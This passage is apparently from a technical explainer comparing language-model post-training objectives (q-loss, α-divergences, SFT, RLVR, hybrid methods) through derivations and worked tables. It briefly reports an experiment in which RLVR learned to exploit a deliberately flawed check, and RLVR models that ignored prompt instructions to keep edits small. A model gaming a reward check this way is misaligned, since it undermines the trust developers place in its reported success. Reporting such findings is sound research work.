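Subtracting a constant leaves the average gradient unchanged. The algorithm also subtracts the mean pseudo-reward of the prompt's other rollouts, which makes the gradient less noisy.

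Suppose training has left a model with probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.01 for the three correct outputs, and 0.04 for a wrong one.

| Output | Target | Model | α = 1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First correct | 0.20 | 0.90 | −0.78 | −0.53 | −0.0015 |
| Second correct | 0.44 | 0.05 | 7.8 | 1.97 | 0.0022 |
| Third correct | 0.36 | 0.01 | 10 (35 without the ceiling) | 5.0 | 0.0036 |
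| Wrong | 0 | 0.04 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

At α = 0.001, every correct output has a pseudo-reward close to 0 and the wrong one has −1. This is the usual right-or-wrong reward shifted down by 1, so training is almost the same as REINFORCE. At α = 1, the first output gets a negative pseudo-reward even though it is correct, because its probability under the model is more than four times its probability under the target. Training then moves probability from this output to the other two correct ones.

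Computing $t(y)$ requires Z. The algorithm estimates Z from the same four rollouts per problem that it trains on, correcting for the difference between the current model and the base model. Estimating Z separately from 128 base-model samples gave no clear advantage. As in GRPO, a prompt whose rollouts all fail contributes nothing to the update.

The ceiling matters more. Without it, Kruszewski and colleagues found training unstable for α of about 0.5 and above. The ratio $t/\pi$ compares the probabilities of whole outputs, so small differences per token multiply. If the target gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability just 1% higher than the model does, the ratio is about 21,000. The ceiling takes effect once the ratio exceeds 11 at α = 1, 121 at α = 0.5 and about 14,600 at α = 0.25. The algorithm therefore departs most from its divergence at the likelihood end, where the ceiling weakens the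 pull towards correct outputs that the model has nearly stopped producing.

At α = 1 and without the ceiling, the method is an older algorithm called KL-DPG, which minimises the forward KL. Its gradient can also be an average over the base model's outputs:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim t}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] = -\frac{1}{Z}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\big[v(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

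The right side describes rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which developers sample from the base model, discard the wrong outputs and run SFT on the rest. This method uses a fixed pool of samples, which the model can overfit, and it discards nearly all of them on hard prompts. KL-DPG samples from the model being trained, so more of the samples are correct as the model improves.

The factor 1/Z differs between prompts, so the equivalence holds only if each prompt has the same total weight. A pool that keeps every correct sample would contain 500 times as many examples for a prompt with Z = 0.5 as for one with Z = 0.001. Training on that pool would again favor easy prompts, which is how maximizing expected reward differs from maximizing log P.

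### Where the two families meet and part

The comparison with the q-loss takes a few lines of algebra, which build on a theorem by Kruszewski and colleagues. Let $\pi_C$ be the model's distribution over correct outputs, rescaled to sum to 1, so that a correct output has probability $\pi(y) = P\, \pi_C(y)$. The target is 0 for wrong outputs, and so the sum in the α-divergence includes only correct ones:

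$$\sum_y t(y)^\alpha\, \pi(y)^{1-\alpha} = P^{1-\alpha} \sum_y t(y)^\alpha\, \pi_C(y)^{1-\alpha}$$

Putting this into the definition and multiplying by α gives

$$\alpha D_\alpha(t \,\|\, \pi) = \frac{1 - P^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} + \alpha P^{1-\alpha} D_\alpha(t \,\|\, \pi_C)$$

The first term is exactly the q-loss with q = α. The second measures how much the proportions among the model's correct outputs differ from those in the target.

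If only one output is correct, the model can't get the proportions among correct outputs wrong, so the second term is 0. The α-divergence is then the q-loss divided by α. For a fixed α, this division acts like a change of learning rate, so the two objectives are the same.

With several correct outputs, the families still share the reinforcement-learning end. As α approaches 0, the first term becomes 1 − P, and the factor α removes the second. The multiplication by α is necessary here, because the α-divergence itself grows without limit. At α = 1 the right side becomes

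$$-\log P + \mathrm{KL}(t \,\|\, \pi_C)$$

The q-loss ends at −log P alone.

A worked example by Kruszewski and colleagues shows how much the extra term can matter. Of three outputs, the first and third are correct, and the target gives each of these a probability of 0.5. Model A has probabilities (0.33, 0.34, 0.33), model B (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and model C (0.01, 0.1, 0.89). The table compares their divergences, multiplied by α, with the q-loss at q = α. A's two values are equal because its correct outputs have the same proportions as the target. B and C have the same P, so they have the same q-loss.

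| α or q | A, both objectives | B and C, q-loss | B, α × divergence | C, α × divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.341 | 0.100 | 0.103 | 0.106 |
| 0.1 | 0.347 | 0.101 | 0.133 | 0.178 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.103 | 0.288 | 0.524 |
| 1 | 0.416 | 0.105 | 0.570 | 1.668 |

The q-loss ranks B and C above A at every q because they are correct 90% of the time and A only 66%. The α-divergence also ranks both above A near α = 0, but it ranks A above C at α = 0.5 and ranks A first at α = 1.

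Davis and Recht showed that several popular reinforcement-learning algorithms maximise some increasing function of P. The q-loss fits that description, but an α-divergence does not when there are several correct outputs, because B and C have the same P and different divergences.

Whether a task has one correct output depends on what counts as an output. If only the final answer counts, an arithmetic problem with one accepted answer has only one, and the two families coincide. But when a model writes out its reasoning, the output includes that reasoning, so nearly every task has many correct outputs. The same is true of formal proofs, on which Kruszewski and colleagues tested α-DPG.

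Even then, the two methods begin with the same step. Before training, the model is the base model, so its correct outputs already have the target's proportions: $t(y) = \pi(y)/P$ for each of them. Substituting this into the gradient gives

$$\alpha \nabla_\theta D_\alpha = -\sum_{y \text{ correct}} \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{P}\right)^{\alpha} \pi_\theta(y)^{1-\alpha}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) = -P^{-\alpha}\, \nabla_\theta P$$

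which is the gradient of the q-loss. The methods separate only as training changes the proportions.

This holds for the exact objectives, but α-DPG as implemented caps the pseudo-reward of a correct output at 10. A wrong output gets −1, so the gradient weight cannot exceed 11. This rules out the million-fold amplification that Lin and Ie rely on at a cold start. That amplification was unnecessary in the tests because the training problems were solvable and the base model already passed the check on more than half of its attempts.

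Raising α gives more weight to hard prompts, as raising q does, but it also penalises a model for departing from the target's proportions. If a model trained with a higher α solves more problems, that result alone does not show which effect was responsible. Running the q-loss at q = α on the same problems, with the same limit on the weights, would help to separate the two effects.

### Converting between papers

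The likelihood end of an α-divergence also depends on the target distribution. *APO* (Wang, 2025) builds its target from the rewards of each prompt's rollouts and gives all correct rollouts in a group the same probability, regardless of their relative probabilities under the base model. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) derives reinforcement-learning objectives for language models from f-divergences, a larger class that includes the α-divergences.

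Papers also differ in the direction of the parameter. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) and *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) both apply the q-loss to the probability $p$ of each token in a target text. They write the loss as $(1 - p^\alpha)/\alpha$, which becomes −log p at α = 0 and 1 − p at α = 1, so q = 1 − α.

| Source | Printed parameter | Likelihood end | Reinforcement-learning end | Value here | Compares or scores |
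|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and Ie | q | 1 | 0 | q as printed | Success probability of a prompt |
| Wang (APO) | α | 1 | 0 | α as printed | Distributions over a group of rollouts |
| Kruszewski and colleagues (α-DPG) | α | 0 | 1 | 1 − printed α | Distributions over whole outputs |
| Koyamada and colleagues | α | 0 | 1 | 1 − printed α | Distributions over whole outputs |
| Li and colleagues; Wang and colleagues | α | 0 | 1 (as 1 − p) | q = 1 − printed α | Probability of one token |

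An α of 0.9 in the α-DPG paper therefore corresponds to 0.1 here, close to reinforcement learning, while 0.9 in APO is close to the likelihood end. The token-level papers use the same formula, 1 − p, for the end they label reinforcement learning, but the text comes from a dataset and the model generates nothing during training. Li and colleagues also try α = 10, which corresponds to q = −9, well outside the range between the two methods.

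### Penalties that use the same formulas

Tsallis entropy and α-divergences also appear in reinforcement learning as penalties or bonuses added to the reward. The objective then has the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \Omega(\pi)$$

where Ω might be minus the Tsallis entropy of the model, or its α-divergence from a reference model. Lin and Ie distinguish their loss from this older use. Changing the parameter inside Ω changes the shape of the penalty, but the first term is still the expected reward and never becomes a log-likelihood.

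*q-Munchausen Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses Tsallis entropy in this way for small control problems. With ordinary entropy, the best policy gives every action some probability. If three actions have values of 1, 0.5 and −0.5 and the entropy bonus has strength 1, their probabilities are 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. With Tsallis entropy at q = 2, in the paper's scaling, they are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The parameter q determines whether the policy excludes poor actions completely. Excluding them is useful where some actions are unsafe, but changing q does not make the policy imitate examples.

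Penalising an α-divergence from a reference model works similarly. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, analyse this penalty for models trained on human preferences. When the reward is right-or-wrong, their formula implies that the best policy multiplies the reference probabilities of all correct outputs by one factor and those of all wrong outputs by another. This holds for any α, so the correct outputs keep their proportions relative to one another. For a base model that is right half the time, with β = 1, the best success probability is 0.73 under a reverse-KL penalty and 0.71 under a forward-KL penalty. Switching between the two KLs changes the result slightly when they are penalties, but leads to different kinds of training when they are objectives.

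Other methods limit how far the model can move in a single update. Wang cites αPPO, a variant of PPO that uses an α-divergence for this purpose, and contrasts it with APO, where the α-divergence is the objective.

The reverse-KL penalty is an exception to the separation, since adding it to the reward produces a divergence to the target $t_\beta$. This works because the logarithm splits the product $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{v(y)/\beta}$ into a penalty term and a reward term. The q-logarithm of a product has an extra term when q is not 1, so the same derivation fails for the other α-divergences.

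## Is supervised fine-tuning really one end of the line?

SFT on answers alone corresponds to q = 1. But developers usually train reasoning models on texts that include a rationale, which adds a second term to the SFT loss. This term measures how far the rationales in the data are from those the model itself would write, and it vanishes only if the rationales come from the current model. SFT on rationales from another source therefore also trains the model to imitate that source.

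### Splitting the SFT loss

Let $A$ be the distribution that the training rationales are drawn from, such as the rationales a group of annotators would write. The model's posterior, $\pi_\theta(z \mid x, y^*)$, is its distribution over rationales given that it reached the correct answer. In the earlier multiplication example, the first two rationales have posterior probabilities of 0.94 and 0.06.

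Lin and Ie start from the definition of conditional probability:

$$\pi_\theta(z, y^* \mid x) = P\, \pi_\theta(z \mid x, y^*)$$

Taking minus the logarithm, and adding and subtracting $\log A(z)$, gives

$$-\log \pi_\theta(z, y^* \mid x) = -\log P + \log \frac{A(z)}{\pi_\theta(z \mid x, y^*)} - \log A(z)$$

The left side is the SFT loss for one text. Its average over rationales from $A$ is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log P + \mathrm{KL}\big(A \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y^*)\big) + H(A)$$

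The entropy $H(A)$ doesn't depend on the model, so training can only reduce the other two terms. For the multiplication example, the terms are:

| Source of the rationale | SFT loss | −log P | KL term | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first | 0.799 | 0.734 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Always the second | 3.507 | 0.734 | 2.773 | 0 |
| The model's posterior | 0.968 | 0.734 | 0 | 0.234 |

The model has the same success probability in every row. The loss is high when the annotator always writes the second rationale, because the model rarely reaches the answer that way.

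### Three sources of rationales

With one human annotation $z^*$ per problem, the entropy is 0 and the SFT loss is $-\log \pi_\theta(z^*, y^* \mid x)$. This is still a q = 1 loss, but on a different event, in which the model writes this rationale followed by this answer. Since this is one way of answering correctly, raising its probability to 0.5 guarantees that P is at least 0.5. Lin and Ie use this to show that their result about fast escape from a cold start also applies to SFT. They also note that the model learns the annotation whether or not it is right.

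For long rationales, the KL term can be almost the whole SFT loss. Suppose an annotated text has 500 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.8. The SFT loss is then about 112. If the model solves the problem half the time, −log P contributes only 0.69 to that total. Even a model that always answers correctly, and so has a q-loss of 0 at every q, would have a large SFT loss here, and training would keep changing its wording.

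Rejection-sampling fine-tuning takes its rationales from the base model's correct outputs, so throughout training its loss equals, up to a constant, the loss at the likelihood end of the α-divergence family (α = 1). That loss includes a KL term that penalises any change in the proportions among correct outputs. The term has no effect until training has changed the model, so rejection-sampling fine-tuning matches q = 1 only for its first step.

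If the rationales come from the current model's posterior, with fresh samples at every step, the KL term is always 0. Its gradient is also 0, because with $A$ equal to the posterior,

$$\nabla_\theta \mathrm{KL} = -\sum_z A(z)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x, y^*) = -\nabla_\theta \sum_z \pi_\theta(z \mid x, y^*) = -\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

An SFT step then follows the exact gradient of log P. This procedure is expectation-maximisation, which alternates between finding the posterior over the missing data, here the rationales, and raising the average log-probability under that posterior. Lin and Ie describe SFT on fixed annotations as a version that never updates the posterior. We can sample from the posterior by keeping the model's own correct rollouts, as in Davis and Recht's form of the gradient. The method exactly at q = 1 therefore gets its training texts in the same way as RLVR.

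The choice between old and fresh samples also affects how much a model forgets. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that models severely forgot earlier abilities after SFT on samples from the initial model alone. Drawing new samples at the start of each pass through the data reduced the forgetting, and RL, which draws new samples at every step, caused the least. Plain REINFORCE could be as robust as GRPO, so the paper attributes the benefit mainly to the data rather than to how GRPO computes advantages. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) applies the same idea. It keeps the SFT loss unchanged and uses sampling to bring the training texts closer to what the model would write.

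### Differences that q does not describe

SFT and RLVR differ in who writes the training texts and in how they use wrong outputs, and q captures neither difference. SFT on correct texts lowers the probability of wrong ones only because probabilities sum to 1, whereas GRPO gives each wrong rollout a negative advantage. Subtracting the mean reward doesn't change the average gradient, but it changes individual updates, which are computed from a handful of rollouts.

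Rewards can also be graded, as when a program earns 0.6 for passing six of ten tests. RL can maximise the average score directly. The identity above doesn't cover graded scores, because P is the probability of a correct answer. SFT can use such scores only to select or weight its training texts.

RLVR algorithms also include clipping and KL penalties. The effect of a KL penalty is clearest in a formula from the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), where each sampled output's SFT gradient has the coefficient

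$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

When β = 0.1, a correct output that has become 100 times as likely as under the reference model has a coefficient of 0.54 instead of 1. A wrong output that has become 100 times less likely has a coefficient of +0.46, so sampling it raises its probability again. No value of q between 0 and 1 has this effect.

### Is the usual pipeline a switch from q = 1 to q = 0?

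Lin and Ie interpret the pipeline as a switch in q. In their account, the factor 1/P in the SFT stage gets the model out of the cold start, and the move to q = 0 then stops it from fitting errors in the data. The reverse order would bring neither benefit. They did not test this, because their experiments used data without annotated rationales, and they left changing q during training to future work.

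Other experiments support the part about cold starts. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a base model with little mathematics in its pretraining data. When RL followed SFT, the training reward started at about 60%. With two methods that mixed demonstrations into RL from the start, it never exceeded 30% in 500 steps. SFT alone averaged 33.9 on five mathematics benchmarks, and adding RL raised this to 43.7.

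The order of the stages matters too, as Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *SRFT* with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics.

| Training | Average on five mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0 |
| SFT | 47.3 |
| RL | 49.4 |
| SFT, then RL | 52.5 |
| RL, then SFT | 37.4 |

The last row is hard to explain with q alone. For a single prompt, the gradients at q = 0 and q = 1 point in the same direction, so switching between them should not undo what RL has learned. Interference between prompts might account for some of the drop from 49.4 to 37.4, but the KL term explains it more directly. SFT pulled the model towards texts from another source, away from the rationales that RL had made reliable. Fu and colleagues also saw the model's output entropy jump when SFT began.

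*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025) argues that when to switch from SFT to RL depends on more than P. Jin, Lv and colleagues trained two models on a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in a test of generalisation. During SFT, a Llama model's accuracy under the changed rule rose to 17.5% and then fell to 9.0%, while its accuracy under the training rule kept rising. RL then brought accuracy under the changed rule back up to 15.4%, but after too much SFT, RL could no longer restore what was lost. The paper is a rough draft about one small game, but it shows that the success probability on the training task can rise while the model gets worse at something P does not measure.

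### Comparisons with matched data

Many researchers summarise the difference between supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) as "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) traces the phrase to a 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues on synthetic tasks, and warns that such comparisons often mix differences in optimisation, data and model capability.

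Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, controlled for the data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve tasks outside mathematics. GRPO raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct text per problem scored lower than GRPO, but it scored higher with texts from the GRPO-trained model than with texts from a larger model, Qwen3-14B.

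However, GRPO had used eight rollouts per problem. SFT came close to GRPO when trained on about 39,000 correct rollouts, as many as GRPO had found. It matched GRPO when about 98,000 wrong rollouts were added to equal GRPO's total. SFT did better than GRPO when trained on a mixture of texts, 90% from the GRPO-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B.

All these SFT runs used the same loss, so q cannot explain why some generalised better. Training on wrong rollouts even departs from maximising log P, because it raises the probability of failures. Hou and colleagues suggest that wrong rollouts still contain correct intermediate steps. They also found that larger datasets cover more of the rare solution methods. In the identity, this means the rationales come from a broader distribution $A$ than a single annotation per problem can provide.

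The result does not make RLVR unnecessary, since the best data came mostly from a model that RLVR had already trained. Answer format may also explain some of the original gap. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, SFT on one Qwen3-14B text per problem scored 1.1%, far below what guessing would give.

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about forgetting in its literature review. It describes a comparison in which the forward-KL objective fitted only new data, while the reverse-KL objective fitted a mixture that included the old behaviour. The result therefore depended on the targets as well as the direction of the divergence.

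### SFT as reinforcement learning with an implicit reward

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, place SFT inside reinforcement learning instead of at the far end of a line from it. For a demonstration $y^*$, now meaning the whole text, they rewrite the SFT gradient as an average over the model's own outputs:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

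Supervised fine-tuning is REINFORCE with an implicit reward. An output gets zero reward unless it matches the demonstration exactly, in which case the reward is one divided by the model's probability of producing it. If the model would produce the demonstration once in 1,000 attempts, the reward is 1,000.

Wu and colleagues blame this weighting for unstable training and poor generalisation. Lin and Ie rely on the same kind of factor, 1/P, to escape a cold start. The two views are compatible if the factor helps the model learn whatever the data contain faster, useful or not.

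The instability argument is weaker than it sounds, because SFT computes the gradient directly from the demonstration instead of sampling these rare rewards. For a target token with probability $p$, the gradient on the network's score for that token is $1 - p$, which never exceeds 1. An unlikely token's gradient is large only relative to its gradient in reinforcement learning, $p(1-p)$. For $p = 0.001$, the gradient is 0.999 in SFT and about 0.001 in reinforcement learning.

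Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) removes the inverse probability from each token's SFT gradient by multiplying the gradient by the token's probability. The result is the gradient of the q = 0 loss on that token. Like the other token-level methods, DFT changes q without turning SFT into RLVR. SFT's implicit reward also goes to one exact text, while RLVR rewards every output that passes the check, and q does not express this difference.

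A related account uses reward-weighted regression, an older technique that turns reinforcement learning into weighted supervised learning. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, use it to show that SFT maximises a lower bound on expected reward. Suppose the demonstrations are the correct outputs of a reference model that succeeds with probability $c$. Since $u \geq 1 + \log u$ for any positive $u$,

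$$P = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[R(y)\, \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] \geq \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[R(y)\left(1 + \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)\right]$$

The right side equals $c$ times the average log-probability of the demonstrations, plus a constant. If there is one correct output and $c = 0.5$, the bound is exact when the model matches the reference, but it is only 0.79 when the model reaches P = 0.9. SFT thus follows expected reward less closely as the model moves away from the reference, and the parameter q does not account for this distance.

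The same framework suggests why DFT can drift. DFT gives more weight to demonstrations that the model already finds likely, which makes them even more likely. Zhu and colleagues add a penalty on the KL divergence from the base model. After training on 10,000 medical examples, DFT scored below the base model, while the version with the penalty scored above it.

### Adding imitation to reinforcement learning

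Instead of moving between two objectives, a developer can add them. Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, propose a common objective in which $\pi_\beta$ is the distribution of the demonstrations and μ sets the strength of imitation:

$$J_\mu = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(y)] - \mu\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

Its gradient is the reinforcement-learning gradient plus μ times the SFT gradient:

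$$\nabla_\theta J_\mu = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] + \mu\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\beta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

They then write the gradients of many training methods in one form with four parts:

$$\text{mask} \times \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} \times \text{advantage} \times \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$$

The mask represents clipping, and the advantage measures how good an output is. The denominator $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ differs between methods and need not come from a reference model. For SFT, it is the current model's probability, and the advantage is 1. For GRPO, it is the probability under the model that generated the rollouts. Some methods that apply RL to demonstrations set the denominator to 1.

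This form also gives the gradient of the q-loss on a demonstration when the denominator is $\pi_\theta^q$ and the advantage is 1. So q sets only the denominator, which is one of the four parts, and the data, the advantage and the mask still have to be chosen separately. The form is so general that it fits almost any method, so it does not predict which will work best.

Lv and colleagues also conclude that SFT and RL have no intrinsic conflict, because one objective contains both. That holds if the demonstrations are always correct and the model can reproduce them, since imitation then maximises both terms. If 10% of the demonstrations are wrong, the optimum is a compromise. Pure RL would give a success probability of 1 and pure SFT would give 0.9, while maximising $J_\mu$ gives about 0.95 for μ = 1 and 0.99 for μ = 0.1.

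The hybrid post-training (HPT) algorithm uses SFT on a demonstration for each prompt where all the model's rollouts fail, and GRPO for the other prompts. This resembles raising q when P is low, except that a demonstration supplies a correct text even if the model never produces one.

Fu and colleagues' method, SRFT, sums four terms in every batch. Two use demonstrations, one through SFT and one through RL. Of the other two, one raises the probability of the model's correct rollouts and the other lowers the probability of its wrong ones. The RL term on demonstrations treats their original probability as 1, so it multiplies each token's SFT gradient by the token's probability, as DFT does.

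SRFT weights SFT on demonstrations by $0.5\,e^{-H}$ and the term for correct rollouts by $0.1\,e^{H}$, where $H$ is the model's entropy. As entropy rises from 0.2 to 1, the SFT weight falls from 0.41 to 0.18 and the rollout weight rises from 0.12 to 0.27. The model therefore imitates less when it is uncertain, which is meant to protect it from texts unlike its own. In the q-loss, by contrast, a high q gives unfamiliar prompts more weight. Fu and colleagues reported that SRFT averaged 59.1 on five mathematics benchmarks, and that the average fell to 55.1 when they fixed the SFT weight at 1.

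Limozin and colleagues later found that many such methods had looked better than they were because they were compared with faulty SFT baselines. A bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, discarded most of the gradient when a batch was processed in several pieces. Fixing this and a smaller bug raised one SFT baseline from 48.3 to 54.0. SRFT's baseline was faulty because its learning rate was one-tenth of that used in comparable work.

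With a sound SFT stage, SFT followed by RL averaged 57.0 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.2 for SRFT and 52.7 for HPT. SRFT still led on three tests outside mathematics, 62.5 to 59.9. The comparison didn't include a mixed method applied to a model that had already been through a good SFT stage, so the result favours SFT followed by RL but doesn't rule out a benefit from mixing.

### Multiplying two rewards

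Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) combine the signals differently in *Right in the Right Way*. They train a second model, the discriminator, to tell human texts from the first model's outputs. If an output passes the check, the first model's reward is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a human wrote it. If the output fails, the reward is 0.

Suppose 90% of human bug fixes are small patches, but 90% of the model's correct fixes rewrite the whole program. An ideal discriminator would give a patch a reward of 0.9 and a rewrite 0.1. Training then favours patches until the model's proportions match the human ones, when both get 0.5. A q-loss could not make this correction because the loss depends only on the total probability of passing.

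In the bug-fixing experiment, this method raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept edits about as small as those of human programmers. RLVR reached similar accuracy but tended to rewrite the code, despite instructions in the prompt not to. SFT made small edits that often failed the tests, and training on the discriminator's reward alone did not improve accuracy either.

Demonstrations can also help when the check is faulty. On a number puzzle with a deliberately flawed check, RLVR learned to exploit the flaw, while the combined reward raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%. Such a check counts some wrong answers as successes in P and in every objective between q = 0 and q = 1.

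## What does the parameter control during training?

Every q-loss raises the probability of the answers treated as correct in training. When that probability starts small, q determines how long it takes to rise, whether or not the answer is actually correct. When the data contain different answers to the same prompt, q also determines how often a fully trained model gives each one.

### Escaping from a small starting probability

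To compare speeds, Lin and Ie use gradient flow, an idealised form of training that follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. Time then corresponds to the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. For a single prompt, define the score as

$$s = \nabla_\theta \log P$$

Its length, $\|s\|$, measures how sensitive log P is to the parameters. Since $\nabla P = P s$, the success probability grows at the rate

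$$\frac{dP}{dt} = \nabla_\theta P \cdot \frac{d\theta}{dt} = \nabla_\theta P \cdot \big(P^{-q}\, \nabla_\theta P\big) = P^{2-q}\, \|s\|^2$$

At q = 0, a small P slows learning in two ways. The gradient of P is small, so the parameters move slowly, and any given movement changes P very little. At q = 1, the weight 1/P cancels one of these effects, and P grows exponentially as long as the score's length stays constant.

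If that length is 1 throughout, the time to get from a starting probability $p_0$ to a target δ is

$$T_q = \int_{p_0}^{\delta} \frac{du}{u^{2-q}} = \frac{p_0^{-(1-q)} - \delta^{-(1-q)}}{1-q}, \qquad T_1 = \log\frac{\delta}{p_0}$$

With a target of 0.5, this gives the following times.

| Starting probability | q = 0 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.75 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 998 | 60 | 18 | 6.2 |
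| 0.0001 | 9,998 | 197 | 35 | 8.5 |
| 0.00000001 | 100 million | 19,997 | 395 | 17.7 |

From a starting probability of 0.0001, training at q = 0 takes 9,998 units, half of them for the first doubling, to 0.0002. At q = 1, every doubling takes 0.69 units. Better instructions in the prompt therefore help most at the reinforcement-learning end (q = 0). Instructions that raise the starting probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 shorten training by 9,000 units at q = 0 and by only 2.3 at q = 1.

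With the weight that Davis and Recht calculated for GRPO with a very large group, training from P = 0.0001 takes 196 units of time, almost the same as with q = 0.5. In practice GRPO is much slower from this start, because a group of 16 rollouts contains a success only 0.16% of the time.

### How far the escape times hold

A real model's score changes during training. Lin and Ie's first theorem assumes only that the score's length never exceeds some constant C. The integral divided by $C^2$ is then a lower bound on the escape time. As $p_0$ shrinks, this bound grows like $1/p_0$ at q = 0, like $p_0^{-(1-q)}/(1-q)$ for q between 0 and 1, and like $\log(1/p_0)$ at q = 1. By their second theorem, if the length also stays above some positive constant, the escape time grows at these rates and no faster.

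Both assumptions hold in a model with a single parameter θ and $P = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Its score is 1 − P, which falls from almost 1 to 0.5 as P rises to the target. Starting from P = 0.0001, the exact time to reach the target is 10,017 at q = 0 and 10.2 at q = 1, close to the values in the table.

The theorems only cover training until P reaches 0.5, because the score shrinks towards zero as P approaches 1. When P is near 1, q has little effect on training time. In the one-parameter model, raising P from 0.9 to 0.99 takes 94.9 units of time at q = 0 and 92.4 at q = 1.

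The lower limits also hold when training uses many prompts. Training on one prompt can help with others through shared parameters, but each prompt's contribution is limited by its own gradient, and all of these gradients are small at a cold start. Lin and Ie prove that no prompt can reach the target sooner than the limit for a single prompt that starts at the easiest prompt's probability.

Using ordinary minibatch steps instead of gradient flow at most halves the limit if the step size is below $2p_0^q/L$, where L bounds how quickly the gradient of P can change. This condition becomes strict at high q. With $p_0$ = 0.0001, the largest permitted step is 10,000 times smaller at q = 1 than at q = 0. For q = 0, another version of the proof works for any step size, with a slightly different constant.

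The upper limits do not hold for a whole dataset, because prompts can pull shared parameters in opposite directions. Suppose five easy prompts each pull a parameter up with strength 1, measured by their scores, and a hard prompt pulls it down with strength 2. At q = 1 the combined pull is 5 − 2 = 3, so the parameter moves up and the hard prompt's success probability falls. The theory therefore establishes that low q is slow from a cold start, but it does not guarantee that high q is fast on a whole dataset. The evidence for that comes from Lin and Ie's experiments, in which models escaped the cold start only above a certain q.

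These results all assume that training uses the exact gradient of P. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) analyses reinforcement learning that samples answers, with feedback only on whether each one is right. It finds that the number of iterations grows like $1/p_0$ when the other quantities in the bound stay fixed. For an answer of N tokens with k options each, a learner that starts from uniform guesses makes on the order of $k^N$ mistakes, and in the worst case no algorithm can do better. Guessing a four-digit code uniformly, for example, takes about 10,000 attempts on average, whatever weight training then gives the first success. The logarithmic escape time at q = 1 is therefore available only to methods that can use the text of the correct answer, as Lin and Ie's do.

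### Wrong labels

The growth law contains nothing that distinguishes a right answer from a wrong one. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers and 20% of its training labels give the wrong one. If $w$ is the model's probability of the wrong answer, the average loss is

$$J(w) = 0.8\,\ell_q(1-w) + 0.2\,\ell_q(w)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$0.8\,(1-w)^{-q} = 0.2\,w^{-q} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{w}{1-w} = \left(\frac{0.2}{0.8}\right)^{1/q}$$

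At q = 1, the trained model reproduces the 20% error rate. As q decreases, the majority label increasingly outweighs the minority one. The same calculation works when the errors differ, such as when they are spread evenly over 100 wrong answers with 0.2% of the labels each.

| | q = 1 | q = 0.75 | q = 0.5 | q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run share of wrong answers, one wrong answer | 20% | 13.6% | 5.9% | 0% |
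| Long-run share of wrong answers, 100 wrong answers | 20% | 3.3% | 0.06% | 0% |
| Time for one wrong answer to grow from 0.01% to 1% | 23 | 141 | 1,013 | never |

A low q therefore offers much better protection against scattered mistakes than against a single mistake that recurs.

The last row uses the one-parameter model again. When $w$ is small, Lin and Ie's equation for its growth is approximately

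$$\frac{dw}{dt} \approx 0.2\, w^{2-q}$$

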